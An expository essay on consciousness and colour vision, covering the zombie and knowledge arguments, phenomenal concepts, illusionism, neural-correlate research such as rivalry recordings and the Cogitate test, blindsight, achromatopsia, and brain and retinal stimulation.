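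Physicalists who are unpersuaded by the arguments about Mary and zombies hold that brain activity necessitates experience even though no reasoning could reveal the connection. Gertler calls this a brute necessity and points out that both arguments need the assumption that there are none. Dualists ask for another example. Ice keeping its shape is not one, because we can see why it does once we know how H2O molecules bind to one another. If experience is the only case of brute necessity, physicalists need to say why.

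Premise 3 has attracted fewer objections. Some philosophers said that physicalism is only a claim about the actual world, so creatures in other possible worlds cannot refute it. Jackson replied that the argument *is* about the actual world, because if a physical duplicate of our world could lack experience, then our world contains something besides its physical features.

### The argument in the mirror

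Keith Frankish turned the reasoning around in *The Anti-Zombie Argument* (2007), and the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, gives a similar version:

1. It is conceivable that physical matter alone amounts to conscious experience.
2. If that is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, zombies are impossible.

Frankish asks us to imagine a conscious creature that is physically just like us and has nothing non-physical about it. If such a creature is possible, the physical facts about it are enough to make it conscious. A zombie would share those facts, so it would be conscious too, which means zombies are impossible.

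Both arguments rely on the step from conceivability to possibility, so a dualist cannot reject that step to dismiss the mirror argument. Chalmers instead denies that the first premises are equally plausible. He thinks we can describe a zombie world clearly and find nothing wrong with it, whereas nobody can see how purely physical facts would guarantee an experience. Not knowing that such a guarantee is impossible is weaker than conceiving of it. Frankish can reply that we are no better able to survey a complete physical duplicate and see that it lacks experience.

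The dispute is hard to settle because the first premise of each argument depends on what its defender already thinks experience is. Carroll says that someone who accepts physicalism about consciousness would meet a supposed zombie, listen to it talk about the redness of roses, and classify it as conscious. That person thinks the dualist has assumed that experience is something extra, while the dualist thinks the physicalist has redefined "experience" as whatever produces such talk. Mary's case is similar. Chalmers's *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* defends Jackson's original reasoning and starts by assuming that Mary gains new factual knowledge, which Lewis and Dennett deny.

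Carroll also thinks the zombie thought experiment should make us trust introspection less, because zombies would report that introspection had convinced them they were conscious. Whether that follows depends on whether our experience plays any part in producing our reports.

Physicalists cannot avoid this kind of armchair reasoning by pointing to the success of science. They need to claim that a brain state and pain could never occur without each other, and Gertler argues that no observation can show this. They can add that a world without extra laws linking brains to experience is simpler. But simplicity favours a theory only when it fits the evidence as well as its rivals do, and dualists think physicalism fails to fit one piece of evidence, the way red looks.

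### A physicalist explanation of the gap

The reply that Mary learns an old fact in a new way developed into a general defence of physicalism, which Daniel Stoljar named the phenomenal concept strategy. A phenomenal concept is one a person uses to think about an experience in terms of how it feels. Defenders of the strategy grant that the gap is real, that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable. They argue that all three result from how our concepts work, and that one physical state can fall under both a phenomenal concept and a scientific one.

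Brian Loar's 1990 paper, the usual starting point, compares phenomenal concepts to our ability to recognise a kind of thing on sight and think "another one of those" without knowing anything else about it. Such a concept contains no description. We can therefore think of an experience as "one of those" and of a brain state as a pattern of firing in V4, and we cannot work out by reflection alone that they are the same.

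Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, proposes that when someone first sees a new kind of bird, her brain stores a sensory template, which becomes active again when she sees or pictures another. By attaching information to the template, she can use it to think about the bird. Papineau thinks she can also use it to think about the *experience* of seeing the bird. Human beings are not born with templates for colours and get them only by seeing colours. This is why Mary, despite her scientific knowledge, cannot think "seeing red is *this* experience" until she leaves the room. If people were born with a template for red, she could have had that thought inside the room.

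Papineau had earlier suggested that a phenomenal concept works like quotation marks around an experience. It has the form "the experience: ...", with the experience itself, or an imagined copy, filling the blank. But Mary, looking at the grass the next day, can truly think that she is not now having or imagining *that* experience. On the quotation theory this thought could never be true, because it would have to contain the experience or an imagined copy of it. He now says that she can copy the information from the template into a separate mental file, which lets her think about seeing red without reviving the experience.

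Critics ask why the two kinds of concept should pick out the same thing. It took astronomy to discover that "the morning star" and "the evening star" name one planet because each name brings to mind a different appearance of Venus. Loar held that phenomenal and physical concepts both refer directly, with no such appearance in between. *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* (2013) objects that this leaves unexplained why they pick out the same thing. Papineau is willing to concede that identities between experiences and brain states may be unlike all others in this respect, but denies that this makes them false.

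Jackson did not accept the strategy, even after becoming a physicalist. He argued that if knowing everything about a gas's molecules did not entitle us to conclude that the gas is hot, we could just as well say that temperature does not exist and that molecular motion causes everything we attribute to it. Likewise, he thought, physicalists have no grounds for believing in experiences that do not follow from the physical facts.

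### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, offers one argument against every version of the strategy. Let C be whatever the strategy says is special about our concepts, such as their reliance on stored templates. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of a creature that is physically like us but lacks C.

If we can conceive of zombies without C, then the physical facts do not explain C, and the physicalist has replaced one explanatory gap with another. If we cannot, then zombies would have C as well, and C does not explain our knowledge of what it is like to see red. A zombie has no such experience to know about, so its apparent insights into the look of red are empty.

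Katalin Balog replied in 2012 that a physicalist can accept the second gap. On her account, a concept of an experience is partly made of that experience. Any full description of the concept must then mention experience, so we should expect the same gap to appear when we compare the concept with the physical facts. The nature of phenomenal concepts explains the second gap just as it explains the first. Chalmers can count the second gap against physicalism only if he assumes that such gaps reveal something non-physical, which is the point in dispute. Balog argued that neither physicalists nor dualists need to give up their view.

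Others resist the second half of the dilemma. Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, argues that Chalmers misidentifies why zombies cannot share our situation. One plausible reason is compatible with physicalism. If knowing what red looks like requires both the right concept and an experience for it to be about, a zombie could have the concept and still lack the knowledge, even if the account of the concept is correct.

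The strategy works well as a defence of physicalism because it gives a reason to expect a gap even if physicalism is true, which weakens the inference from the gap to dualism. It offers less to someone who has yet to choose a side, because it does not help explain the connection between a particular brain state and the look of red.

### Illusionism and the meta-problem

Illusionists think that defenders of phenomenal concepts concede too much. The zombie argument relies on the unstated assumption that we have the phenomenal character that zombies lack. Frankish denies that we have it. On his view, the brain keeps track of its own visual states and represents them in a simplified and misleading way, as if they had an inner redness. If so, we would not differ from zombies, and a theory of vision would have no extra quality to explain.

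An obvious objection is that an illusion of experience is already an experience. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but if it seems to someone that she is in pain, then she is. Frankish answers that for an experience to seem to have an inner redness is for the person's brain to represent it that way and for her to be disposed to judge and react accordingly, so nothing need have a felt quality. Most philosophers find this very hard to believe, and the illusionist also has to explain why.

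In 2018 Chalmers gave the name "meta-problem of consciousness" to this task of explaining why we think and say that there is a hard problem. Thinking and saying are functions, so the meta-problem counts as one of his "easy" problems, and researchers can study it with ordinary scientific methods. Dualists need to solve it too, but only illusionists believe that solving it would leave nothing left to explain.

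Jackson's later work contains a possible answer. If colour vision evolved to help our ancestors find food in forests, it had to detect complicated similarities in the light that edible things reflect. Normally we discover such similarities only after gathering a lot of information, but colour vision lets us see them at a glance, just as we see that something is round. So we take redness to be a simple feature of a red rose, like its shape. No physical feature of the rose is both that simple and shared by red things, so we conclude that redness is not physical.

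This explains why colour might seem simple, but it explains less well why the belief is so stubborn. Someone who measures two lines that look unequal soon accepts that they are the same length, even though they still look different. But people who learn how colour vision works rarely conclude that the red of the rose does not look like anything.

Suppose scientists one day fully explain why we believe in phenomenal character without appealing to it. Illusionists would then say that the belief could be true only by coincidence. A dualist can reply that a full explanation would include phenomenal character, or that we know our experiences directly and do not infer them as the cause of our beliefs. Chalmers has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a physicalist, but he regards it as certain that he has experiences.

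### What would follow

If either argument is sound, physical facts do not determine what the rose looks like to the person seeing it. That would rule out the identity theory and functionalism. It would not establish that people have souls, and Gertler notes that most contemporary dualists favour property dualism and do not try to show this.

It also does not follow that those properties do anything. In 1982 Jackson thought that they had no effect on the brain, relying on the belief that physical events have only physical causes. Robinson (2016), in *Why Frank should not have jilted Mary*, argues that this belief is optional, and that without it the knowledge argument does not lead to epiphenomenalism. But giving up the belief only allows that experience could act on the brain, without showing that it does. An interactionist who thinks that the look of the rose helps to move a hand towards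 it needs other grounds for that claim.

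## Which neural activity goes with seeing

Physicalists and most dualists agree that seeing a rose goes with some particular activity in the brain. Neuroscientists define the neural correlate of the experience as the smallest set of neural events that is enough for it in a given brain. They specify the smallest set because the activity of the whole brain is presumably enough for anything a person sees, so pointing to all of it would tell us very little.

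### Holding the stimulus fixed

If a researcher shows someone a rose and then a teacup, activity changes almost everywhere in the visual system, from the cones to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The experience changes too, so the comparison can't show which neural changes go with the experience and which go only with the light. To separate them, the researcher has to keep the light the same while the experience changes.

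Binocular rivalry lets researchers separate neural activity that follows the stimulus from activity that goes with seeing. A researcher can use mirrors or coloured glasses to show a picture of a rose to the left eye and a picture of a teacup to the right. People usually see the rose for a few seconds, then the teacup, then the rose again, rather than a blend, though both pictures stay in front of their eyes. Blake and Logothetis (2002), in *Visual competition*, reasoned that if an object can vanish for several seconds while the stimulus stays constant, neural activity must be fluctuating somewhere along the visual pathways. A cell whose firing changes when the person reports a change is a candidate for the correlate of seeing, while a cell that fires in the same way throughout is following the stimulus.

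An older explanation of rivalry was that the two eyes compete, through V1 cells that take input from only one eye. Logothetis, Leopold and Sheinberg (1996), in *What is rivalling during binocular rivalry?*, tested this by swapping the two pictures between the eyes several times a second. If one eye dominated for a few seconds at a time, the viewer would see the picture change at every swap. Instead, people kept seeing the same picture through several swaps, which suggests that the pictures were competing rather than the eyes. Tong, Meng and Blake (2006), in *Neural bases of binocular rivalry*, concluded from imaging and perceptual studies that competition takes place at several levels, including some where the signals from the two eyes are still separate.

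### Recordings from monkeys in the 1990s

Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to pull levers to show which of two rival pictures they saw. On some trials the researchers actually changed the picture, to check that the animals were reporting what they saw. The researchers recorded from single cells while the monkeys responded.

In 1996 David Leopold and Logothetis reported that about 18 per cent of the cells they tested in V1 and V2, and about 38 per cent in V4, changed their firing with the monkey's report. Some V4 cells fired more when the picture they preferred was hidden from the monkey. Hesse and Tsao (2020) cite a 1997 study by Sheinberg and Logothetis in which 90 per cent of IT cells followed the report.

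These figures suggested that activity mostly follows the stimulus in early areas and the experience in late ones. Crick and Koch had already argued in 1995 that people are not directly aware of activity in V1. Human imaging also seemed to fit. In 1998 Frank Tong and colleagues found that the fusiform face area, a face-selective region on the underside of the brain, responded when people reported that their perception had switched.

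Later evidence on V1 is less clear-cut. *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding* describes recordings from macaques in which one eye saw a rapid series of changing patterns, which can keep a still picture shown to the other eye out of sight for a long time. This stronger way of hiding a picture suppressed the response of V1 cells to the tilt of the hidden lines, especially in cells that take input from both eyes. So V1 does play a part in whether a picture is visible. But V1 may simply be passing on a weaker signal, as if the hidden picture had lost contrast, in which case its activity is required for seeing but may not be part of the correlate.

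### Two faces taking turns

The 1990s experiments suggested that if the cells that respond to a face are firing strongly, the animal sees the face. This rule held fairly well for IT. In October 2026, Janis Hesse, Doris Tsao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a preprint reporting that the rule fails over short intervals.

The researchers used a technique related to binocular rivalry called binocular flash suppression, which Starr (2026) describes in *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality*. Macaques wore glasses with one red and one cyan lens, so that each eye could receive a different picture. The researchers showed a face to one eye and, while it was still there, suddenly showed a different face to the other eye. In people, the new face replaces the old one in view, although the first eye still receives the old one. The monkeys did not report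 what they saw, so the researchers tested human volunteers and confirmed that the second face dominated what the volunteers saw.

Electrodes recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in the face-responsive parts of IT and in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The team first showed each face alone to learn which pattern of activity went with it. According to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026), when both faces were present, the neurons alternated between representing the seen face and the suppressed one instead of settling on the pattern for the second face. They switched roughly every 60 milliseconds while perception presumably stayed steady. In ordinary rivalry, perception changes every few seconds.

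Earlier researchers had found only weak traces of unseen pictures in the brain. 侯 (2026), in *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知*, reports that here the signals for the seen and hidden faces were about equally strong, and the team could reconstruct both faces from the neural activity. The only difference Starr mentions between the two phases is that neurons responded more sharply to the features of the seen face during its turns than to those of the hidden face during its turns.

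Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, a neuroscientist in Athens, told 侯 why nobody had noticed the switching in such experiments before. Older equipment recorded one neuron at a time, so researchers averaged over many trials and many cells. The switches happen at different moments on each trial, so averaging blurs them together. Averaging may also explain how the 1990s figures could be right. If a cell responds more sharply during the seen face's turns, its average over a second or more would tend to follow perception, even though the cell spends part of that time responding to a face the animal does not see.

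John Sakon, at the University of California, Los Angeles, was less surprised. He noted that researchers had recorded a similar flicker between two patterns in rats, though that study was about how the animals represent their surroundings. Lucia Melloni, of Ruhr University Bochum, praised the work as careful but said it does not address why the brain becomes conscious of one face rather than the other.

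Her point means that an identity theorist who says that seeing a particular face *is* a certain pattern of firing in IT has to add something, because the hidden face produces its pattern there too. The addition might be the sharper tuning, activity in some later area that responds to only one of the two phases, or a process that adds up signals over much longer than 60 milliseconds. Someone could also propose that experience itself flickers, and that people have glimpses of the first face too brief to notice or remember. The recordings do not show which of these possibilities is correct. They also come from only two monkeys, whose experience the team had to infer from human reports.

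### What two theories predicted

Two theories dominate the search for the correlate, and they point to different parts of the brain. *Global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and Stanislas Dehaene and others turned into a theory about neurons, holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that run side by side without consciousness. Information about the rose becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace" of widely connected neurons, which makes it available to all these processes at once, including those for memory, speech and planning. Entry happens suddenly, when a signal is strong enough for activity to spread and sustain itself. The theory's defenders call this ignition, and they place much of the workspace in the prefrontal cortex.

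Giulio Tononi proposed *integrated information theory* in 2004. He started from experience and asked what a physical system must be like to have it. Each experience is unified, so he requires that the system's parts constrain one another's past and future states in ways they could not separately. To measure this, a theorist imagines cutting the system in two at different places and finds the cut that makes the least difference to it. The size of that difference is called phi. If some cut makes no difference, phi is zero and there is no single system to be conscious. Among overlapping systems, the theory identifies consciousness with the one whose phi is greatest. Its defenders think this system probably lies towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense grids. Some also use the theory to explain why space looks extended.

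Supporters of both theories had collected favourable evidence for years, mostly in separate experiments. In the Cogitate project they agreed on a joint test and wrote down in advance what would count as failure. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Dehaene and Tononi are among the co-authors.

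The team showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. The faces and objects could point left, right or forward. Participants watched for two rare targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and did not have to respond to anything else. The team scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs but follows it slowly. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields and is much better at timing. The remaining 34 had electrodes in or on the brain. The theories disagreed on three points:

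| Question | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry the content of the experience? | The prefrontal cortex has to carry it | The back of the cortex carries it best, and prefrontal signals add nothing | Both carried the category, but the prefrontal cortex carried little about orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | A prefrontal burst of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds when it appears and another when it goes, with silence in between | Activity at the back lasts as long as the experience | Activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, and there was generally no burst when it went |
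| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Category-selective visual areas with the prefrontal cortex | V1 and V2 with category-selective areas, for as long as the experience lasts | Frontal areas synchronised with early visual ones, but the areas at the back did not stay synchronised |

Using recordings from implanted electrodes, the team trained a computer program to tell faces from objects when these were irrelevant to the task, then tested it when they were relevant. The program was right more than 95 per cent of the time with signals from the back of the cortex, for roughly as long as the picture lasted. With prefrontal signals it was right about 70 per cent of the time, and only for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

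Each theory therefore failed on a point its supporters had chosen. Global workspace theory has trouble with orientation because people plainly see which way a face is pointing, so the workspace ought to contain that information. The missing burst when a picture disappears is also a problem, because the disappearance changes experience and should update the workspace. For integrated information theory, the lack of lasting synchrony matters more than the successful decoding, because the theory ties consciousness to connections within a network. Its supporters had agreed beforehand that the decoding prediction was not critical.

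The results do not rule out either theory, however. The experiment tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, and a theorist can revise those claims while keeping the idea of a workspace, or of phi. Unlike in rivalry, stimulus and experience changed together, because everyone could see every picture clearly. It is therefore hard to blame the failures on faint signals, but activity that lasted as long as the picture could be following the picture alone rather than the experience of seeing it.

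Hesse and Tsao's recordings also pose a problem for the workspace view. If the prefrontal cortex represents a suppressed face as strongly as a visible one, reaching the prefrontal cortex is not enough to make information conscious. A defender can answer that the suppressed face never triggers ignition and that information about it never reaches the other systems. Testing this would require recording from many more areas at once.

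### Before and after the experience

Even when the stimulus stays the same, brain activity on "seen" and "unseen" trials can differ for reasons other than the experience itself. A person may see a faint picture because she happened to be paying attention just before it appeared, so comparing the two kinds of trial will also pick up that earlier attention. Once she sees the picture, she may recognise it, remember it, decide on an answer and press a button, all of which happen more on "seen" trials.

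Reporting by button press matters most for the debate over the frontal lobes. In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues scanned people during rivalry and, in some sessions, asked them only to watch. The researchers inferred what people saw from involuntary eye movements and pupil size. Much of the frontal activity that had accompanied a change in perception dropped away when people did not have to report it. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from electrodes in human brains, describes a similar pattern, in which sustained activity in the ventral temporal cortex follows what people see and briefer frontal activity may serve the report. In one study it covers, face-selective sites on the underside of the brain responded more strongly to faint faces that people reported seeing than to those they missed, and the difference was larger at sites further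 forward. But people in that study reported at once, so the result does not fully separate seeing from reporting.

Hesse and Tsao used their own no-report design in *A new no-report paradigm* (2020). They put a face and an object into rivalry and gave each picture its own small spot for the monkey to look at. When the monkey stopped seeing a picture, it also stopped seeing that picture's spot, so its gaze showed which picture it saw. Many IT cells still followed perception, so reporting cannot fully explain the 1990s results. They could also tell from the same population which picture was hidden. They concluded that IT has no group of cells that reflects only what the animal sees, and that single cells carry a mixture of information about the seen and hidden pictures. The later discovery of rapid switching suggests that at least some of this mixture is spread out in time.

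The role of the frontal lobes is still disputed, even with no-report designs. In 2022 Vishal Kapoor and colleagues inferred what monkeys were seeing during rivalry from their eye movements, and found that the activity of prefrontal cells changed with it. Ned Block has argued that people who don't have to report a change will often notice it and think about it anyway, so frontal activity might reflect those thoughts. He suggested looking for stimuli whose changes are so dull or so hard to notice that they prompt no thoughts, though it is then harder to be sure that the experience changes at all.

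No-report designs use signs such as eye movements to infer what people see, so that the act of reporting doesn't affect the brain recording. But eye movements count as evidence of experience only because they earlier matched what people said they saw. Researchers therefore still depend on reports to interpret the recording, which limits what the method can show about whether phenomenal consciousness ever occurs without access.

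### Is experience continuous?

So far everyone has assumed that the viewer's experience lasts as long as she looks. In The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and the psychologist Michael Pitts, both co-authors of the Cogitate paper, blame this assumption for the field's lack of progress. They think the idea of waking life as a continuous "stream" of conscious representations has misled researchers, and they compare experience to ragtime, with its offbeat notes and uneven rhythms. Others have blamed shifting definitions, crude measurements or the private nature of experience for the lack of progress.

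If they are right, part of the Cogitate test needs re-examining. Integrated information theorists predicted lasting activity because they assumed that a face shown for 1.5 seconds produces a 1.5-second experience. Workspace theorists assumed the same duration, but supposed that the brain stores the content silently between the two bursts of activity. If the viewer is conscious of the face only now and then, activity that lasts the whole time could be too long to be the correlate of the experience, and a single burst at the start might be enough for the experience that does occur.

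This is hard to test because researchers rely on people's reports to find out what they experience, and people usually report that a face they are looking at stays in view. Fallon and Pitts can reply that people judge the content of their experience well but its timing poorly. This is somewhat plausible, since a person checking whether she still sees the face is likely to see it at that moment. But Fallon and Pitts would need some independent sign of when experience stops and starts. Without one, an experimenter could explain away almost any mismatch between brain activity and reports by changing when the gaps are supposed to occur.

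### What a perfect list of correlates would explain

If the search succeeded and scientists listed the neural correlate of every visual experience a person can have, doctors could use the list to work out whether a patient who cannot speak or move sees the light in the room. The list would also be evidence against any theory that put the correlate in the wrong place. Interactionists could also use it to identify which brain events occur in the right place and at the right time to interact with an experience, a detail they can leave vague at present.

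A rule might also replace the list. Similar shades might go with similar patterns of activity regularly enough for a formula to predict which shade would go with a new pattern. Such a rule can work without an explanation. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula that accurately gave the wavelengths of the visible light that hydrogen gives off, but nobody knew why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913.

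Bohr derived the wavelengths from how electrons behave, but it is less clear that anyone could ever derive a formula for colour experience in a similar way. Chalmers denies that anyone could do this for the look of red. Papineau would take each line of the list as an identity, while Chalmers would take it as a consequence of psychophysical laws, and adding to the list would not settle which of them is right.

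A list made only from recordings also has a more ordinary weakness. A correlate is defined as activity that is *enough* for the experience, but a recording shows only that the two occurred together. To find out whether the activity is enough, someone has to produce it directly, for example by stimulating the brain, and see whether the experience occurs.

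## What happens to seeing when the brain is changed

Studies of people who have lost part of the visual brain help show which brain activity is necessary for a visual experience, and stimulating the brain helps show which is enough to produce one.

### Seeing without V1

Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls a monkey named Helen, whose V1 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had removed. She seemed completely blind until Humphrey, then a student, began playing with her and offering her pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts. Weiskrantz then tested DB, a man who had lost V1 on one side of his brain and said he saw nothing in half of his visual field. When Weiskrantz pressed him to guess, DB could tell where an object was and what shape it had. DB was astonished that his guesses were right, and Weiskrantz named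 the ability blindsight.

Researchers have since tested GY more than any other patient with blindsight. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of his left V1, and he says he has lost all vision to his right. Yet Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, reports that in some conditions GY is right almost every time about which way something on that side is moving.

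Not every patient with V1 damage can detect a target in their blind area. *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway* (Ajina, Pestilli and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of 17 such patients. A target appeared in the blind area during one of two intervals, and the patients had to say which. None could describe the target, though a few sometimes sensed movement, but 12 chose the right interval more often than chance. All 12 had an intact bundle of nerve fibres that runs from the relay in the thalamus to the motion region hMT+ and bypasses V1. In the other five, the bundle was badly damaged or the researchers could not trace it.

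Most researchers have taken blindsight to be vision without any experience. Phillips thinks that the patients do have visual experience, but that it is so faint and strange that they deny it. Whether someone says she saw a faint light depends on how strong a signal she needs before she is willing to say yes. If she is asked which of two intervals contained the light, she only has to pick the one with the stronger signal, so her caution no longer matters. A cautious person with weak conscious vision would therefore deny seeing anything and still choose well. The patient GY has compared a moving target to a black shadow on a black background, and he once suggested that his awareness of a faint stimulus should score "minus one or minus two". Phillips points out that unawareness has no degrees, so GY was probably describing very dim awareness.

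Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply with an experiment that Navindra Persaud and colleagues published in 2011. Persaud's team weakened the stimuli in GY's good field until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the good field and 3 per cent in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, so he does not seem to have been generally more cautious there. Phillips can answer that GY applies a stricter standard to the blind field because what happens there is too odd to count as seeing. Michel and Lau object that a vague feeling that something is present could not tell GY which of two things it was.

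Patients' answers also depend on how researchers ask. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found the usual signs of blindsight in the patient GR in two experiments. In a third, they let GR choose between several degrees of clarity and concluded that GR's vision was conscious but badly degraded. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) goes further and reports that blindsight seems to disappear when researchers use scales of this kind. But Michel and Lau cite a patient who claimed some awareness on more than half of the trials and still performed at chance in four tasks out of five.

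*Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, December 2025) describes eight people with damage to the visual pathway. All eight reported at least a few experiences in the blind area, and four did so often. One described these as static noise on an old television and another as a fog. The other four reported only about six to twelve instances each, some of them when their eyes had strayed towards the target. For most of the patients, changes in pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements matched their reports of awareness.

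TN lost his sight at 52, when two strokes damaged the visual cortex on both sides. *Blindsight colour perception opens up new questions about vision* (Young, 2025) describes how an experimenter put a red block and a green block in front of him and asked him to reach for the red one. TN protested that he could not see any blocks, but when asked again, he picked up the red one in a single movement. Sometimes he turned an object over for up to a minute before its colour suddenly "pierced" his eye. *On the bright side of blindsight* (de Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, 2024) reports that he was fully aware of the colour. That report relied on informal observation, so the case is more a reason to test other patients in the same way than a measurement.

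If Phillips is right, some faint experience can survive the loss of V1, so blindsight is not an example of visual ability without experience. If Michel and Lau are right, GY can tell apart features that he does not experience. Either way, losing V1 removes nearly everything a person would ordinarily see in the matching part of the scene.

Vision loss seems to depend on the state of the cortex rather than on the light reaching the eye. KeAi Publishing's *A visual illusion makes flashes disappear in patients with damage* describes a November 2026 study in which Peng Zhang and colleagues flashed a red bar on a rotating ring just as the ring reversed direction. The motion makes the bar appear away from its real position. Five patients with V1 damage could normally see a bar just outside their blind area, but it vanished when the motion shifted its apparent position towards that area. Two other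 patients had an intact early visual cortex but damage to the fibres leading to it. They saw the bar inside their blind area, where the eye could send the cortex no usable signal. Two patients are very few, but the result suggests that V1 can support visual experience at a location without input from that location.

### Losing colour

Damage further along, on the underside of the occipital lobe, can cause cerebral achromatopsia, a loss of colour vision that leaves much of the rest of sight intact. In 1987 Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman described a painter, Jonathan I., who saw the world in greys after a car accident at the age of 65. Food looked so repellent that he closed his eyes to eat, but this did not help much, because the tomato he imagined was as black as the one on his plate. His dreams lost their colour too. He still knew which colours his favourite paintings contained, but he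 could no longer see or picture those colours.

Other patients cannot see colours but can apparently still imagine them. In 1996 and 1997, groups led by Jeffrey Shuren and Paolo Bartolomeo each described one such person, judging by their answers to questions about absent objects. So imagining a colour does not always require everything that seeing it requires. In 2006 Seth Bouvier and Stephen Engel compared 92 published cases and found that the loss of colour vision varied greatly in severity and usually came with other visual problems. The damage tended to overlap in a region close to the one that responds to colour in brain scans. Some people lose colour in only one half of the visual field, so a single rose could look red on one side and grey on the other.

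### Producing experiences with a current

In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin placed an array of 80 electrodes on the visual cortex of a blind woman. When they passed a current through one, she often saw a small spot of white light, or phosphene. Different electrodes produced spots in different places, roughly where the map of the visual field in V1 would predict.

Several such spots produced at once tend not to merge into a shape, so it is hard to build a picture out of them. In 2020 Michael Beauchamp, Daniel Yoshor and colleagues got round this by stimulating points on the cortex one after another, as one might trace a letter on someone's palm. Sighted and blind volunteers recognised the letters, and one blind person recognised up to 86 shapes a minute. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a 57-year-old woman, blind for 16 years, learned to identify some letters during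 the six months she had 96 fine electrodes in her visual cortex. His group has since worked with two blind volunteers, and reported in 2025 that the activity of cells near the electrodes could predict whether the person would see a phosphene and how bright it would be.

Implants in the eye are more advanced. In a 2025 trial by Frank Holz and colleagues, people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration received a wireless chip under the retina. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read noticeably more of an eye chart than before. Implants reproduce colour less well. According to *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* (2024), most people with retinal implants see white, blue or yellow spots, though nine users of one device saw eight colours, including pink and brown, when researchers varied the current. *Color and cellular selectivity of retinal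 ganglion cell subtypes* (Paknahad, Loizos and colleagues, 2021) links the colour to the frequency of the electrical pulses.

Stimulation beyond V1 produces more elaborate experiences. Most of the evidence comes from people with epilepsy, whose doctors have put electrodes in the brain to find the source of their seizures. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective sites in a patient who was looking at Parvizi. The patient said that Parvizi's face had turned into somebody else's. Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported in 2017 that stimulating face-selective sites made another patient see parts of faces on objects such as a ball, and that stimulating colour-selective sites made the patient see rainbows.

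In 2008, Dona Murphey, Yoshor and Beauchamp reported the closest match between the colour a brain site responds to and the colour a person sees when that site is stimulated. An electrode over a colour region in one patient recorded its largest responses when the patient looked at blue-purple. When the researchers sent a current through the same electrode, with nothing on the screen, the patient saw blue-purple in the part of the scene that spot of cortex normally responded to.

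A current spreads, however, and the cells it excites send signals to others. These experiments show that activity starting at one site is enough for an experience in a brain that is otherwise awake and working, but not that activity at that site is enough by itself.

### Olo

Researchers can now make a change of this kind at the first step of vision, one cell at a time. No ordinary light excites only the M (middle-wavelength) cones, because every wavelength that affects them also affects at least one of the other two kinds of cone. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) mapped a patch of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each person's retina and identified each one's type. They then tracked the eye's movements and fired about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second at chosen cones. When they aimed only at M cones, people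 saw a small square of extraordinarily vivid blue-green, which the researchers called olo.

Five people made 222 colour matches in the experiments. All of them had to add white to olo to match it with the purest blue-green light available, which means that olo lay outside the range of colours that ordinary light can produce. When the researchers aimed each dose of laser light two cones away from its target, the colour shifted back towards the laser's own. Three of the five had co-written the study, though they did not know which condition they were seeing. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the light the cones absorbed went to neighbours of the intended cone, so nobody has yet seen the colour that M cones alone would produce. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that olo is a more saturated green, not a new colour, a dispute that depends partly on what counts as new.

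Ren Ng, one of the authors, told PsyPost (*Scientists create a new color never before seen by human eyes*) that he had expected to see the "greenest green you never saw". The blue-green surprised him, even though he knew what the laser would do to the cones. A specialist might have guessed better, because earlier experiments had shown that people tend to see blue-green when the M cones' signal outweighs that of the long-wavelength cones. But researchers learned this by asking people what they saw, as one would expect from Levine's account of the explanatory gap.

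### From dependence to constitution

Physicalists often appeal to results like these. Their argument runs:

1. Specific changes to the visual brain bring about specific changes in visual experience.
2. The best explanation is that visual experience consists in activity of the visual brain.
3. So visual experience probably consists in brain activity.

Premise 1 is well supported. The losses and additions affect one half of the scene, colour or faces, rather than causing a vague effect such as a general dimming. The blue-purple spot had a specific colour and location.

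Premise 2 is the problem, because an interactionist expects the same results. Neither lesions nor stimulation can show whether brain activity causes experience or constitutes it. If activity N in a colour region causes the experience of blue-purple by a psychophysical law, a surgeon who produces N with an electrode will make the person see blue-purple. If the laser causes a combination of signals that has never occurred before, the person may well have an experience that nobody has had before. As long as the laws are as detailed as the physicalist's identities, the two views agree about every case in this section.

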